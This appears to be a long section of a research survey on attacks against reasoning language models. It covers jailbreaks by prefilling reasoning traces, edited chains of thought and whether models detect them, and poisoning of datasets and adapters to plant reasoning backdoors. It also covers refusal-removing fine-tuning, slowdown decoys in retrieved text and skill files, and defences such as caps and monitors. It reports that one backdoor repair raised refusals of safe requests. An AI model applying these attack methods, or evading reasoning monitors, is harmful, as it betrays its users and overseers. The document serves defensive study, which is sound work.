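Some interfaces let a customer write the beginning of the model's reply, which is useful for controlling its format. A few also accept text for the reasoning trace. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) tested whether supplying text for the trace can get a model to answer harmful requests.

They tested 100 requests on three models under six conditions, which gave 1,800 cases. The attacker either supplied harmful reasoning or did not, and supplied no opening for the answer, a generic opening that agreed to help, or an opening that restated the particular request. The table shows the attack success rates.

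| Pre-filled text | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Generic opening | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Generic opening and reasoning | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Specific opening | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| Specific opening and reasoning | 97% | 76% | 0% |

Inserted harmful reasoning had practically no effect alone but a large effect when the attacker also wrote the opening of the answer. Brůna and colleagues suggest that this depends on where the inserted text stops. The inserted reasoning ended with a complete sentence, after which a model can continue in many ways, including with a refusal. The opening of the answer stopped mid-sentence, so the model could do little except finish the sentence. The attacker had fixed the first few tokens of the answer, where a refusal usually begins. The explanation is plausible,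 but the experiment didn't vary where the reasoning ended.

Only DeepSeek's interface had a real field for the reasoning trace. For the other two models, the attacker placed an imitation trace at the start of the visible answer, so the Gemini results concern forged reasoning in the model's own turn. DeepSeek V4 Flash also graded all the answers, though a human check of 100 answers matched its grades in 92% of cases.

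Brůna and colleagues' reasoning text failed on its own, whereas Ye and colleagues' forgeries worked even though they were in a user's message, which is a weaker position. The two studies used different models, but their texts also differed. Brůna and colleagues took theirs from Wizard-Vicuna-30B, an older model with its safety training removed, so it probably didn't sound like the target models. It also planned the harmful task, whereas Ye and colleagues' forgeries gave a reason why the task was allowed. Perhaps a model needs such a reason, even an absurd one, before its trace can overcome a refusal. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of text on the same models.

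Fewer interfaces now allow this attack. OpenAI's interfaces ignore a pre-filled answer, and some Claude models newer than Haiku 4.5 reject it. Google's native interface for Gemini 3 doesn't accept one either, but Google's OpenAI-compatible interface still did at the time of the tests. Claude Haiku 4.5's results show that a model can resist the attack even when the interface allows it.

### Recovering from inserted thoughts

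A model that reasons step by step could, in principle, notice that an inserted thought makes no sense and start again. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, using distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They began each reasoning trace with one of four kinds of text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, or reasoning with errors that led to a wrong answer. They left the trace open so the model could correct itself.

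When asked directly, the larger models recognised irrelevant thoughts as unhelpful almost every time. But when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning traces, the models mostly continued them. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

Larger models recovered less well from short irrelevant thoughts, each the first tenth of a reasoning trace about another question. With these thoughts, the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times that of the largest, although the largest was more accurate without them. Two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, showed similar patterns.

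Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures. In 28, the model continued the inserted line of thought. In 29 of the 30, it stopped to check itself, but it checked details of the wrong problem without noticing the mistake. Adding a phrase that prompted the model to think again helped most when the inserted reasoning was erroneous, but accuracy in those cases still reached at most about half its normal level.

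Yang and colleagues tested nearly the same jailbreak text in the user's message, written from the user's viewpoint, and in the reasoning trace, written from the model's. Larger R1 models resisted the attack better in the message but worse in the trace. A safety test that covers only users' messages could therefore rank these models in the wrong order.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports much more favourable results. It tested nine open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all of them could solve. The experimenters interrupted a model's own correct trace at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through and altered the latest step, for example by adding an error, a false fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. They then let the model finish eight times. In most cases the majority of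 its answers were still correct, and larger models did better.

The two results are compatible because the models had different material to work from. Von Recum and colleagues left the model's earlier reasoning in place, so it could detect the break and return to the problem. Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning, so the model had only the question to guide it. Even in the newer study, early changes did more damage. When an unrelated line of thought appeared a tenth of the way through the reasoning on a logic problem, adding the word "Wait" after it raised the share of successful recoveries by 20.5 percentage points, so the models had not been recovering reliably on their own.

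Doubt seems important to recovery. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning, and this share rose immediately after most alterations. Paraphrasing the model's own earlier steps preserved their content but removed most of the hesitation, and only about 8% of the sentences that followed expressed doubt. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, including deliberate errors. An attacker might therefore do more harm with confident wording than with an obvious mistake, though the experiment didn't combine the two.

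### A wrong result after correct steps

In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took DeepSeek-R1's correct reasoning on an arithmetic problem and changed one or more digits of the result, leaving the steps that led to it intact. They then gave the altered reasoning back to a model as its own previous thought. They call the effect "compromising thought".

In one example, the correct product was 159,973,388,714,262 and the altered trace gave 159,973,389,714,262. DeepSeek-R1 worked through the multiplication again and reached a correct running total of 159,973,350,017,180, with only 38,697,082 left to add. It then wrote down the altered product, which is too large by one million, instead of the sum its own calculation led to.

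They measured the effect with

$$r = \frac{D_T}{2D_T - D_C},$$

where $D_T$ is the number of altered digits and $D_C$ is the number of them that the model adopted. Full resistance gives 0.5 and full adoption gives 1. On word problems with one altered digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1.00, o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini 0.50. Models were more likely to notice when more digits had changed. Warnings that the earlier reasoning might be wrong helped DeepSeek-R1 but not every model.

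The effect clearly exists, but the rates are very uncertain. The set of word problems contained only six questions, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Cui and colleagues also didn't test what happens when the same wrong number is presented as the user's own calculation, so we can't tell whether the models trusted the result because it seemed to be their own or because someone had supplied a worked solution.

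### Can a model tell that a thought isn't its own?

If a model could recognise foreign text in its trace, it could treat that text with suspicion. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Half of the traces had been changed, so chance accuracy was 50%. Even after a warning that someone might have changed the trace, the models did only slightly better than chance on most tests, and without the warning they did no better than chance. They often failed to detect that the second half of a trace was missing or that another model had written the whole trace.

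The models were no better at detecting changes to their own traces than to other models' traces. They apparently look for oddities in the reasoning and have no special knowledge of how they would have reasoned. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they identified it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but they almost never found a step that someone had reworded or removed.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some commercial models were better at recognising inserted text. They chose trivial questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as independent or blockbuster games, and inserted reasoning that argued for the opposite choice. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) identified about 35% of the insertions as foreign and never labelled its own text as foreign. It returned to its usual preference in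 48.6% of cases. Claude's real reasoning trace was not accessible, so the researchers inserted an imitation of it in the visible reply.

Whether a model noticed an insertion had little to do with whether it resisted it. Rewriting the text in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to call it foreign but barely changed how often they followed it. Whether they followed it depended mainly on whether it contradicted their usual preference. Models also seldom mentioned the insertions unless someone asked. Nobody would ask in an actual attack, so the ability to notice insertions offers less protection than the detection rates suggest.

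### How much role confusion explains

Role confusion explains forged reasoning well, because the model gives outside text the authority of a role that the text doesn't have. It can't explain the recovery experiments in the same way, because the inserted thoughts were inside the reasoning tags. A model that treated them as reasoning had read their role correctly, and its mistake was to trust them without checking. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that attributing a text to oneself is different from acting on it, at least when the stakes are trivial.

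Typed tags made the attack on MiniMax-M2.5 about five times as successful, so style can't be the only cue, even for forged reasoning. This is still a form of role confusion, because the tags are ordinary text and a model that gives them weight is relying on another cue that anyone can imitate. Ye and colleagues themselves found that plain statements about who was speaking changed the probe's scores. The evidence counts only against the narrower claim that models rely on style alone.

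Edelman and colleagues separated the two kinds of cue more directly. They gave models conversations in which either the content or the apparent structure was misleading, and asked who had sent a particular passage. Every model was often wrong in both cases, but some relied more on content and others more on structure. In a set of simple tool tasks, attacks that combined both cues to impersonate a user succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, against which they succeeded 72.5% of the time. In these tests, the attacker could insert any characters into the tool output, whereas real software may filter them. The attacks also imitated users rather than the model's reasoning.

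A model's own wording may be a cue in itself, apart from the general sound of reasoning. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain Llama 3.1 70B was about the next token while it read replies by itself and by four other models. The measure was entropy,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of each possible next token $v$. Entropy was lowest for the model's own replies, whether they appeared as its own turn, as the user's or without any tags. Placing a reply in the model's turn lowered it further. Wording and role marker therefore had separate effects. The version of the model without chat training showed almost no difference between its own text and that of others. Low uncertainty isn't the same as trust, and these were ordinary chat replies, but the result fits the agents' greater vulnerability to their own style.

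Training may determine which cue matters most. When Edelman and colleagues trained small experimental models against attacks that imitated the content of a role, the models became increasingly vulnerable to attacks that imitated its structure. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B in the same way also left it vulnerable to structural attacks. Differences in training could explain why the models Ye and colleagues attacked responded so strongly to style while MiniMax-M2.5 needed the tags as well, although nobody has compared how their developers trained them.

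## Reasoning corrupted through training data and model add-ons

Poisoning changes the model itself before anyone uses it, whereas the attacks in the last two sections work through text in the model's context and stop working when that text is gone. An attacker alters some of a developer's training examples, or publishes an altered model or adapter (a small set of extra weights). The model then produces the corrupted reasoning on its own for as long as someone uses those weights.

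Poisoning can plant either a backdoor or a learned tendency. A backdoor needs a trigger, such as an odd phrase that only the attacker knows, while ordinary users set off a learned tendency whenever they raise a particular subject. The tendency therefore reaches more people, but it is also easier to find, because a tester only has to ask about the subject and is unlikely to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

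*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of planting a false reasoning step, and did so without any training. Prompts of the time often included a few worked examples for the model to imitate. The attack added a trigger to some of the example questions and an extra step to their solutions, such as multiplying the result by 2.1. When the trigger appeared in a new question, the model added the same step. Across six sets of problems, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time on GPT-4, 87.1% on PaLM 2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5 and 76.6% on Llama 2. Simpler attacks on the worked examples succeeded at most 18.3% of the time. *BadChain* required the attacker to control the victim's prompt every time, but putting the false reasoning into training data removes that requirement.

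### Altered traces with correct answers

Developers can easily check the answers in a training set, often with a program. An attacker can get past this check by altering only the reasoning traces. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried this on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, adding altered examples to s1K, a public set of 1,000 worked problems. Each altered trace drifted from the original problem into a different one but was still followed by the correct answer to the original problem.

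With the largest dose, about 17% of the training set, 63.75% of the model's traces on the chosen problems ended on the wrong problem, but only 14% of its answers did. Foerster and colleagues attribute the difference partly to self-correction, but they found text explicitly questioning the switch in only 17 of 680 traces. Much more often, the model returned to the original problem without comment when it began its answer.

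The training itself probably explains much of this. Fine-tuning on a question $x$ with an altered trace $T^*$ and a correct answer $A$ increases

$$\log p(T^* \mid x) + \log p(A \mid x, T^*).$$

The first term trains the model to write the altered trace, and the second trains it to answer correctly anyway. When Foerster and colleagues also trained the model on false answers to one type of problem, 84% of its answers to that type were corrupted.

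*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several of the same researchers, avoided the conflict by targeting questions that the training set didn't contain. The researchers added reasoning about a target subject to the traces of other problems. For example, the trace of a chemistry problem might recommend a particular VPN, a service that hides a user's internet traffic. The chemistry answer stayed correct, and no example in the set taught the model how to answer a privacy question.

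The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model, on data with 1% of the examples altered (10 of 1,000 in the chemistry tests and 200 of 20,000 in the programming test). The table shows how often the planted behaviour appeared in answers to 100 new questions on the target subject.

| Altered traces | Planted behaviour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Recommending a fictional chemistry textbook | 79% |
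| Chemistry | Treating only benzene-like structures as aromatic | 43% |
| Chemistry | Recommending a particular VPN | 69% |
| Chemistry | Overstating the anonymity a VPN provides | 22% |
| Mixed programming tasks | Using an unverified library in web-scraping code | 98% |

The original model did none of these things. The textbook and the chemistry misconception never appeared in answers on other subjects. Misconceptions were harder to plant than recommendations, probably because they conflict with what the model learned in earlier training.

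Chaudhari and colleagues describe the target tasks as unseen. The questions were unseen, but the altered traces contained reasoning about the target subject. The model therefore carried a VPN recommendation from one setting to another, rather than developing the preference from training on ordinary chemistry.

The poisoned models also scored higher on benchmarks. In the VPN recommendation test, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 88.2% on MATH-500, from 39.4% to 51.0% on the science test GPQA, and from 20.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2024. The baseline is the model before any training on reasoning traces, so the gains come from the 99% of examples that were not altered. When Chaudhari and colleagues varied the share of altered examples, attack success rose from zero to over 80% at a share of 2%, while benchmark scores stayed about the same, so a developer who judges a dataset by these scores would still have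 good reason to adopt a poisoned one.

Larger models were more vulnerable over the range tested, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. At 1.5 and 3 billion, training on the dataset lowered benchmark scores, so people would have little reason to use it. Longer reasoning didn't protect the 14-billion-parameter model. The attack's success rate for recommendations stayed at around 80% whatever the thinking budget. For a planted misconception, it fell by 12 points as the budget grew from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but recovered at 4,096 and above.

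### What further training removes

Later training on clean data may not remove the effects of poisoning. When Chaudhari and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on a clean dataset of the same size, attack success went from 81% to 80%. They also used 10,000 mathematics examples to give a 3-billion-parameter model preference training, which teaches a model to favour better solutions over worse ones. Attack success fell from 60% to 51%, a difference that could be chance with 100 test questions, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63.8% to 51.2%. Neither dataset was designed to address the planted behaviour, so there was little reason to expect the training to remove it.

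Backdoors planted in the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of general text, can also last. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from scratch, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. Clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor. The largest model produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of the test prompts, but a prompt counted if any of 32 attempts succeeded. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 8% per attempt would be enough, since

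$$1-(1-0.08)^{32} \approx 93\%.$$

This experiment planted a command and not a way of reasoning, so it bears only on how long poison lasts.

### Screening reasoning datasets

Checking only the questions and answers would not reveal any of the altered examples in *Thought-Transfer*. The evidence of tampering is only in the reasoning traces, where unintentional mistakes and changes of direction are common. When Foerster and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 look for logical inconsistencies, it flagged 63.8% of one poisoned set but also 43.9% of the clean examples.

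Chaudhari and colleagues tested two other filters. The first used perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, and did not separate poisoned traces from clean ones. A threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones. For the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the consistency of each trace. At a threshold that removed 14% of the clean traces, this filter removed 41% of the poisoned traces in which the planted passage was added at the end, but only 18% of those in which a language model had blended it in.

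Applied to 1,000 examples with 10 blended ones, that threshold would remove about 139 clean examples and two poisoned ones, leaving the poisoned share close to 1%. The rater did better when the planted subject was unrelated to the problem. Counting names that recur across traces might also help, since the same textbook or brand has to appear in several of them, but Chaudhari and colleagues didn't test this.

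Even careful readers of training data can miss a trait that it passes to a model, because the data may never mention the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), however, attributes this effect to LoRA, a common method of training adapters.

### A backdoor in an adapter

An attacker who publishes an adapter controls its training completely and doesn't have to get poisoned examples through anyone else's checks. In *Unreal Thinking*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider an adapter that is advertised as improving reasoning but contains a backdoor. The model complies with a harmful request when the request contains a fixed trigger.

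They planted the backdoor in two stages, because teaching a model the harmful answers and matching traces at the same time tended to be unstable. After the first stage, the trigger made the model give a harmful answer, but the trace before it was harmless or leaned towards refusal. The second stage taught the model to write harmful reasoning that matched the answer.

Chang and colleagues tested three chat models from 2023 and 2024, with and without the trigger. They measured how often the trace followed the planted harmful pattern and how often the answer was harmful. The table gives both rates, in that order, for the StrongREJECT requests.

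| Model state | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage one, with trigger | 0% / 100% | 0% / 94% | 0% / 90% |
| After stage two, with trigger | 99% / 97% | 99% / 100% | 98% / 90% |
| After stage two, no trigger | 0% / 2% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 2% |
| After repair, with trigger | 0% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The second stage changed the traces but hardly affected the answers, which were already harmful. The trigger therefore controlled the answer whatever the trace contained. This resembles Foerster and colleagues' result, probably because in both cases the training had paired traces with answers that didn't follow from them. A safety monitor that reads the reasoning step by step would have more trouble with the first-stage model, whose traces look harmless.

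Ordinary safety tests could make the adapter look like an improvement. Without the trigger, the original DeepSeek model gave harmful answers to 33% of the requests and the backdoored version to only 2%. Chang and colleagues report that the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also rose from 39% to 81%, but the 81% comes from a setting with five attempts per problem. With one attempt, the score was 51%.

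To repair the models, Chang and colleagues trained them further on traces that analyse the safety of the request, work on the task, and then check the planned response against the safety analysis. This nearly eliminated the harmful answers, and it doesn't require knowing the trigger. It probably worked where the clean training in *Thought-Transfer* failed because it dealt directly with the planted behaviour. But it also increased false refusals. On XSTest, which includes safe requests that sound dangerous, the share of safe requests refused outright rose from 15% to 34% for DeepSeek, from 16% to 30% for Qwen and from 14% to 22% for Llama. Repairing a different planted behaviour, such as hidden advertising, would need different training data, so a developer would first have to guess what the behaviour was.

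### Fine-tuning that removes refusals

Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it to comply with harmful requests in general, without a trigger. *The dark deep side of DeepSeek* (Xu, Gardiner and Belguith, 2025), a preliminary study from the University of Bristol, found that 240 harmful examples were enough. The share of harmful replies to 100 test requests rose from 2% to 96% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and from 8% to 78% for Mistral-7B, a non-reasoning model.

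The training examples contained only requests and harmful answers, but they also changed the model's reasoning, so an attacker can corrupt a model's reasoning without writing any reasoning traces. The model rarely considered safety in its traces any more, and when it did, later steps overrode the concern. Sometimes it gave itself a profession, such as cybersecurity expert, much like the self-jailbreaking models that Yong and Bach studied.

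Xu and colleagues conclude that the ability to reason makes such attacks worse, but their comparison is weak evidence for this. The two models come from different families, and Mistral's lower rate was mostly due to irrelevant replies, whereas they discarded replies in which the reasoning model had misunderstood the question. *Reasoning That Leaks, Fine-Tuning That Amplifies* (2026), a later Bristol study of six reasoning models and three others, finds that even before an attack, reasoning models can be more harmful than the models they were built from. Yong and Bach found the same.

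### How likely is this in practice?

Research groups and companies publish most of the popular reasoning datasets. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, OpenThoughts-114k has about 76,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face, Nvidia's OpenMathReasoning has 12,000 and s1K has 2,000. Researchers routinely reuse such datasets. Chang and colleagues, for example, trained on 5,000 examples from OpenThoughts. Download counts don't measure how many models people train on the data, but one poisoned dataset could clearly reach many developers. The attacker would have to tamper with an established dataset or persuade people to adopt a new one, and none of these experiments tested how hard that is.

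*Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) reports an experiment that planted a vulnerability in a model for only about $100. Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model files can lead a programming agent to run an attacker's code.

Nobody appears to have documented a real attack that corrupted a model's reasoning through a shared dataset or adapter. Real attackers have used simpler methods. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads. These models used altered chat templates, the small programs that format a conversation for the model, and in some cases malware hidden at the end of the model file. The scan checked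 only for these two methods and did not cover datasets, so it could not have found a model that had learned corrupted reasoning.

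## Attacks that make a model reason too long or stop too soon

An attacker can also target the length of the reasoning trace. Making a model reason for too long costs its operator money and keeps users waiting. Making it stop too soon can leave the user without an answer, or cause the model to skip a check it would otherwise have made. The answer may still be correct, especially when the model reasons for too long, so the user may notice nothing wrong. Long reasoning may also weaken refusals, as discussed earlier, but this section covers attacks whose goal is to change the length itself.

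Models also overthink without an attacker, for example by checking a simple sum several times. A slowdown attack adds something to the input that makes the trace longer than it would have been for the same request. Its strength is the slowdown factor

$$S = \frac{R_{\text{attack}}}{R_{\text{normal}}},$$

where $R$ is the number of reasoning tokens. Ordinary overthinking is already part of $R_{\text{normal}}$.

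### Decoy problems in retrieved text

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) studied applications that retrieve web pages or documents to answer a user's question. The attacker hides a decoy problem in one of these sources, along with a pretext for the model to solve it and leave the solution out of its answer. The user gets a normal answer, but the application's operator pays for the extra reasoning.

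Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest on problems that let them check many small steps and go back whenever a check fails. The hardest problems do not make the best decoys, since three early reasoning models spent an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

They tested a general-purpose decoy on nine models. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens for five of them, without and with the attack, on two sets of factual questions. The FreshQA questions came with long Wikipedia articles, and the SQuAD questions came with short passages.

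| Model | FreshQA | Factor | SQuAD | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 | 13 | 160 → 7,440 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 | 6 | 220 → 4,450 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 | 6 | 150 → 2,940 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 | 13 | 160 → 6,120 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 | 5 | 140 → 2,870 | 20 |

The factor of 46 for o1 is high mainly because the SQuAD questions are easy and take few reasoning tokens without the attack. The attack added about 7,300 tokens on SQuAD and 6,600 on FreshQA, where the factor was only 13. Accuracy changed little. o1 still answered every SQuAD question correctly, and GPT-5's accuracy on FreshQA fell from 84% to 80%, a drop that could be due to chance with only 100 questions. Decoys written to fit the retrieved article were more effective, with a factor of up to 27.7 for GPT-5 on FreshQA.

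Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. But their other results don't show a steady trend. From o3-mini to GPT-5, the factor rose from 4 to 6 on FreshQA but fell from 35 to 20 on SQuAD. The oldest of the OpenAI models, o1, had the highest factor on both.

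They also hid decoys in files that programming agents read. The most effective place was a skill file, which tells an agent how to do a particular kind of task. Decoys there multiplied reasoning tokens by 4.3 for Codex with GPT-5.4, 2.8 for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.7 for OpenCode with Kimi K2.6. All the finished programs still passed their tests. Counting only reasoning tokens can understate the extra work, because some agents also wrote programs to solve the decoy. Claude Code's output rose from 2,495 to 10,545 tokens.

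### What a slowdown costs

If a reasoning token costs $p$, the attack adds

$$p \, R_{\text{normal}} \, (S - 1)$$

to the cost of each request. GPT-5's price in the study was $10 per million output tokens. For a million SQuAD questions, the reasoning would cost $1,500 normally and $29,400 under attack. For a million FreshQA questions, it would cost $5,600 normally and $36,100 under attack. The attack therefore adds more to the bill on FreshQA ($30,500 against $27,900), although its slowdown factor there is only a third as large. At Claude Fable 5's price of $50 per million, 3,900 reasoning tokens cost 19.5 cents per question.

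A user with a flat-rate subscription can also attack the provider directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a model to write short, natural-looking puzzles that require very long reasoning. Across ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the replies averaged 18,759 tokens. The shortest puzzles produced replies 287 times as long as the prompt, though this ratio does not measure slowdown. The reasoning was about seven times as long as for ordinary questions, and only 1.56 times as long as for problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

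### Delay over many steps

In *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker first leads an agent to a web page that the attacker controls. The page contains a long problem and instructions that stay in the agent's history, which make it reason at length in later steps too. In a simulated shop, gpt-oss-120b's average time per task rose from 28 to 310 seconds once it had reached the page, though it still bought the right item in 96% of cases.

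The models in this study date from 2023 to 2025. The strongest attacks required access to the model's weights; with only API access to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack succeeded in roughly 30% to 48% of attempts.

Extra steps also cost money because the agent normally sends its whole history back to the model each time. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, calculate the total input for $N$ calls as

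$$N P + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\, T,$$

where $P$ is the length of the initial prompt and $T$ is the length of each tool result. If $P$ is 2,000 tokens and $T$ is 3,000, ten calls process 155,000 input tokens and twenty process 610,000. An attacker who controls a tool can therefore run up a large bill with long results that invite further calls, even if the model reasons little at each step. In tests on six model families, the most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 at list prices, while no honest session cost more than 2.5 cents.

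*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) reports that chains of tool calls raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times while the agent still completed its task. The experiment used an emulator with fixed tool results, and the agent's long outputs were in its tool calls, so the figure can't be compared with the slowdown factors for reasoning.

Delay can be dangerous when a model drives a car. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which write out their reasoning as they plan the car's path. Response time rose linearly with the number of reasoning tokens. Misspelled or scrambled instructions made the reasoning much longer in 24.8% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 10.2% for Alpamayo 1.5. In 4.7% and 8.8% of scenes, respectively, the models wrote no reasoning. The attacker could try many versions of an instruction on the same scene, which would be unrealistic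 on the road. In simulated driving with one random version per step, some slowdowns still occurred, but the reasoning never disappeared.

### Reasoning that ends too soon

Cui, Cai and Wang (2025), in *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack*, found that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes returned an empty answer when its prompt contained the reasoning from an arithmetic problem. The most effective of their shortened prompts caused this in 65% of attempts. The researchers thought the model was writing its end-of-reasoning marker too early.

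Cui and Zuo (2025), in *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, showed that the marker was missing. The model finished its trace and stopped without starting an answer. It wrote nothing when they asked it to continue from such a trace, but answered normally once they added the marker. An operator could presumably repair these failures in the same way.

Cui and Zuo's attack makes the end-of-reasoning marker appear early. The model hasn't finished reasoning, so it continues in the answer and may hit the length limit before reaching a result. Under the conditions most favourable to the attack, an average of 96% of answers lacked the correct result. The reasoning trace is short, but the model may do as much computation as it would without the attack, or more.

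They suggest two defences, searching the output for stray markers and telling the model to ignore them, but report no tests of either. A filter would also have to be adapted to each deployment, because DeepSeek's own service and other companies' versions of R1 responded to different markers. These experiments don't show whether models newer than R1 have the same weakness.

Some attacks make a model skip its reasoning. *To Think or Not to Think* (2025) demonstrated this on open-weight models, including the DeepSeek-R1 series. According to the survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), the attacker can either plant a backdoor during training or add text to the prompt. The model then answers faster but often less reliably, and a monitor that reads traces has nothing to examine. The booking assistant, for example, might enter the user's age without considering whether the restaurant needs it. A backdoor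 can also make a model overthink when a trigger appears, as in *BadThink* (2025).

Zaremba and colleagues found that a "Think Less" prompt greatly shortened o1-mini's reasoning and made jailbreaks more effective against it. The prompt had less effect on o1-preview. They note that an operator can watch for unusually short reasoning. This requires only the token count, so it is possible even when the trace is hidden.

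### Caps on reasoning

The simplest defence against slowdowns is a cap on the number of tokens. Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handled one request at a time, where 10% of the requests were malicious.

| Maximum reply length (tokens) | Computing time used by attackers | Fall in honest requests served per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 8,000 | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16,000 | 57.2% | 44.7% |
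| 32,000 | 64.3% | 49.8% |

A low cap limits the damage, but the simulation didn't test how it affects hard questions, because the legitimate requests were easy factual ones. The models used an average of 12,338 reasoning tokens on AIME problems, so a cap of 4,000 would cut many of those traces short. The same cap would limit decoys written to fit the retrieved article, which raised GPT-5's average trace on FreshQA to as much as 15,500 tokens. It would do little against the general-purpose decoy on factual questions, where the average stayed below 4,000. A general-purpose service therefore can't rely on one cap for all requests.

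The cap also has to cover the whole reply, because a model whose reasoning trace is cut off early may continue reasoning in its answer. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), which involved no attacker, found that this could make the answer up to ten times longer on hard problems. Cutting off the trace early also lowered accuracy.

Lower effort settings only partly protect against these attacks. Under Kumar and colleagues' attack, o1 used 10,180 reasoning tokens at high effort and 4,940 at low effort, which is still about six times the 810 tokens it normally used at high effort. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, because the attacker controls only the retrieved text. This should work well for simple questions, but some short questions need a lot of reasoning about a long document.

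### Filters, monitors and caching

Kumar and colleagues also tried to remove the decoys from the retrieved text. Three standard guardrails flagged none of them, probably because the decoys contain nothing harmful. Using GPT-4o to keep only relevant text stopped the slowdown from decoys that fitted the context, but accuracy was only 30%, compared with 60% without an attack or a filter. With general-purpose decoys, the filter did not stop the slowdown, and accuracy fell to zero. Paraphrasing the text worked better, with slowdown factors of 1.5 and 0.5 and accuracy of 40% and 50%. However, the accuracy figures are unreliable, because the attack without a defence apparently raised accuracy to 100%.

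Li and colleagues measured this trade-off more systematically by testing two defences on 50 shopping tasks with Llama 3.1 70B. The first discarded retrieved text that scored below a relevance threshold. The second stopped the agent if the reasoning tokens used in any step exceeded the average by a set number of standard deviations.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Honest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 87% | 95% correct |
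| Relevance threshold 0.5 | 68% | 81% correct |
| Relevance threshold 0.9 | 22% | 41% correct |
| No monitor | 87% | 100% completed |
| Limit at 3 SD | 80% | 93% completed |
| Limit at 1 SD | 38% | 55% completed |

Neither defence stopped most attacks without also ruining many honest tasks. The monitor struggles partly because it checks each step separately, so false alarms accumulate. If each honest step had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the limit, a ten-step task would finish only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). The attack also spreads its extra reasoning over many steps, so each one looks less unusual.

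Limits on the whole session avoid some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues combined a limit on total spending with limits on prompt size, growth of the history and repeated tool calls. These limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that they replayed. In a live test, they blocked all 10 attacks and let all 20 legitimate tasks finish, but those tasks had only four steps, so the test gives little evidence about longer legitimate tasks. Of 95 public tool-server repositories that Zhang and colleagues examined in full, only 17 had any of these safeguards and only one limited cost.

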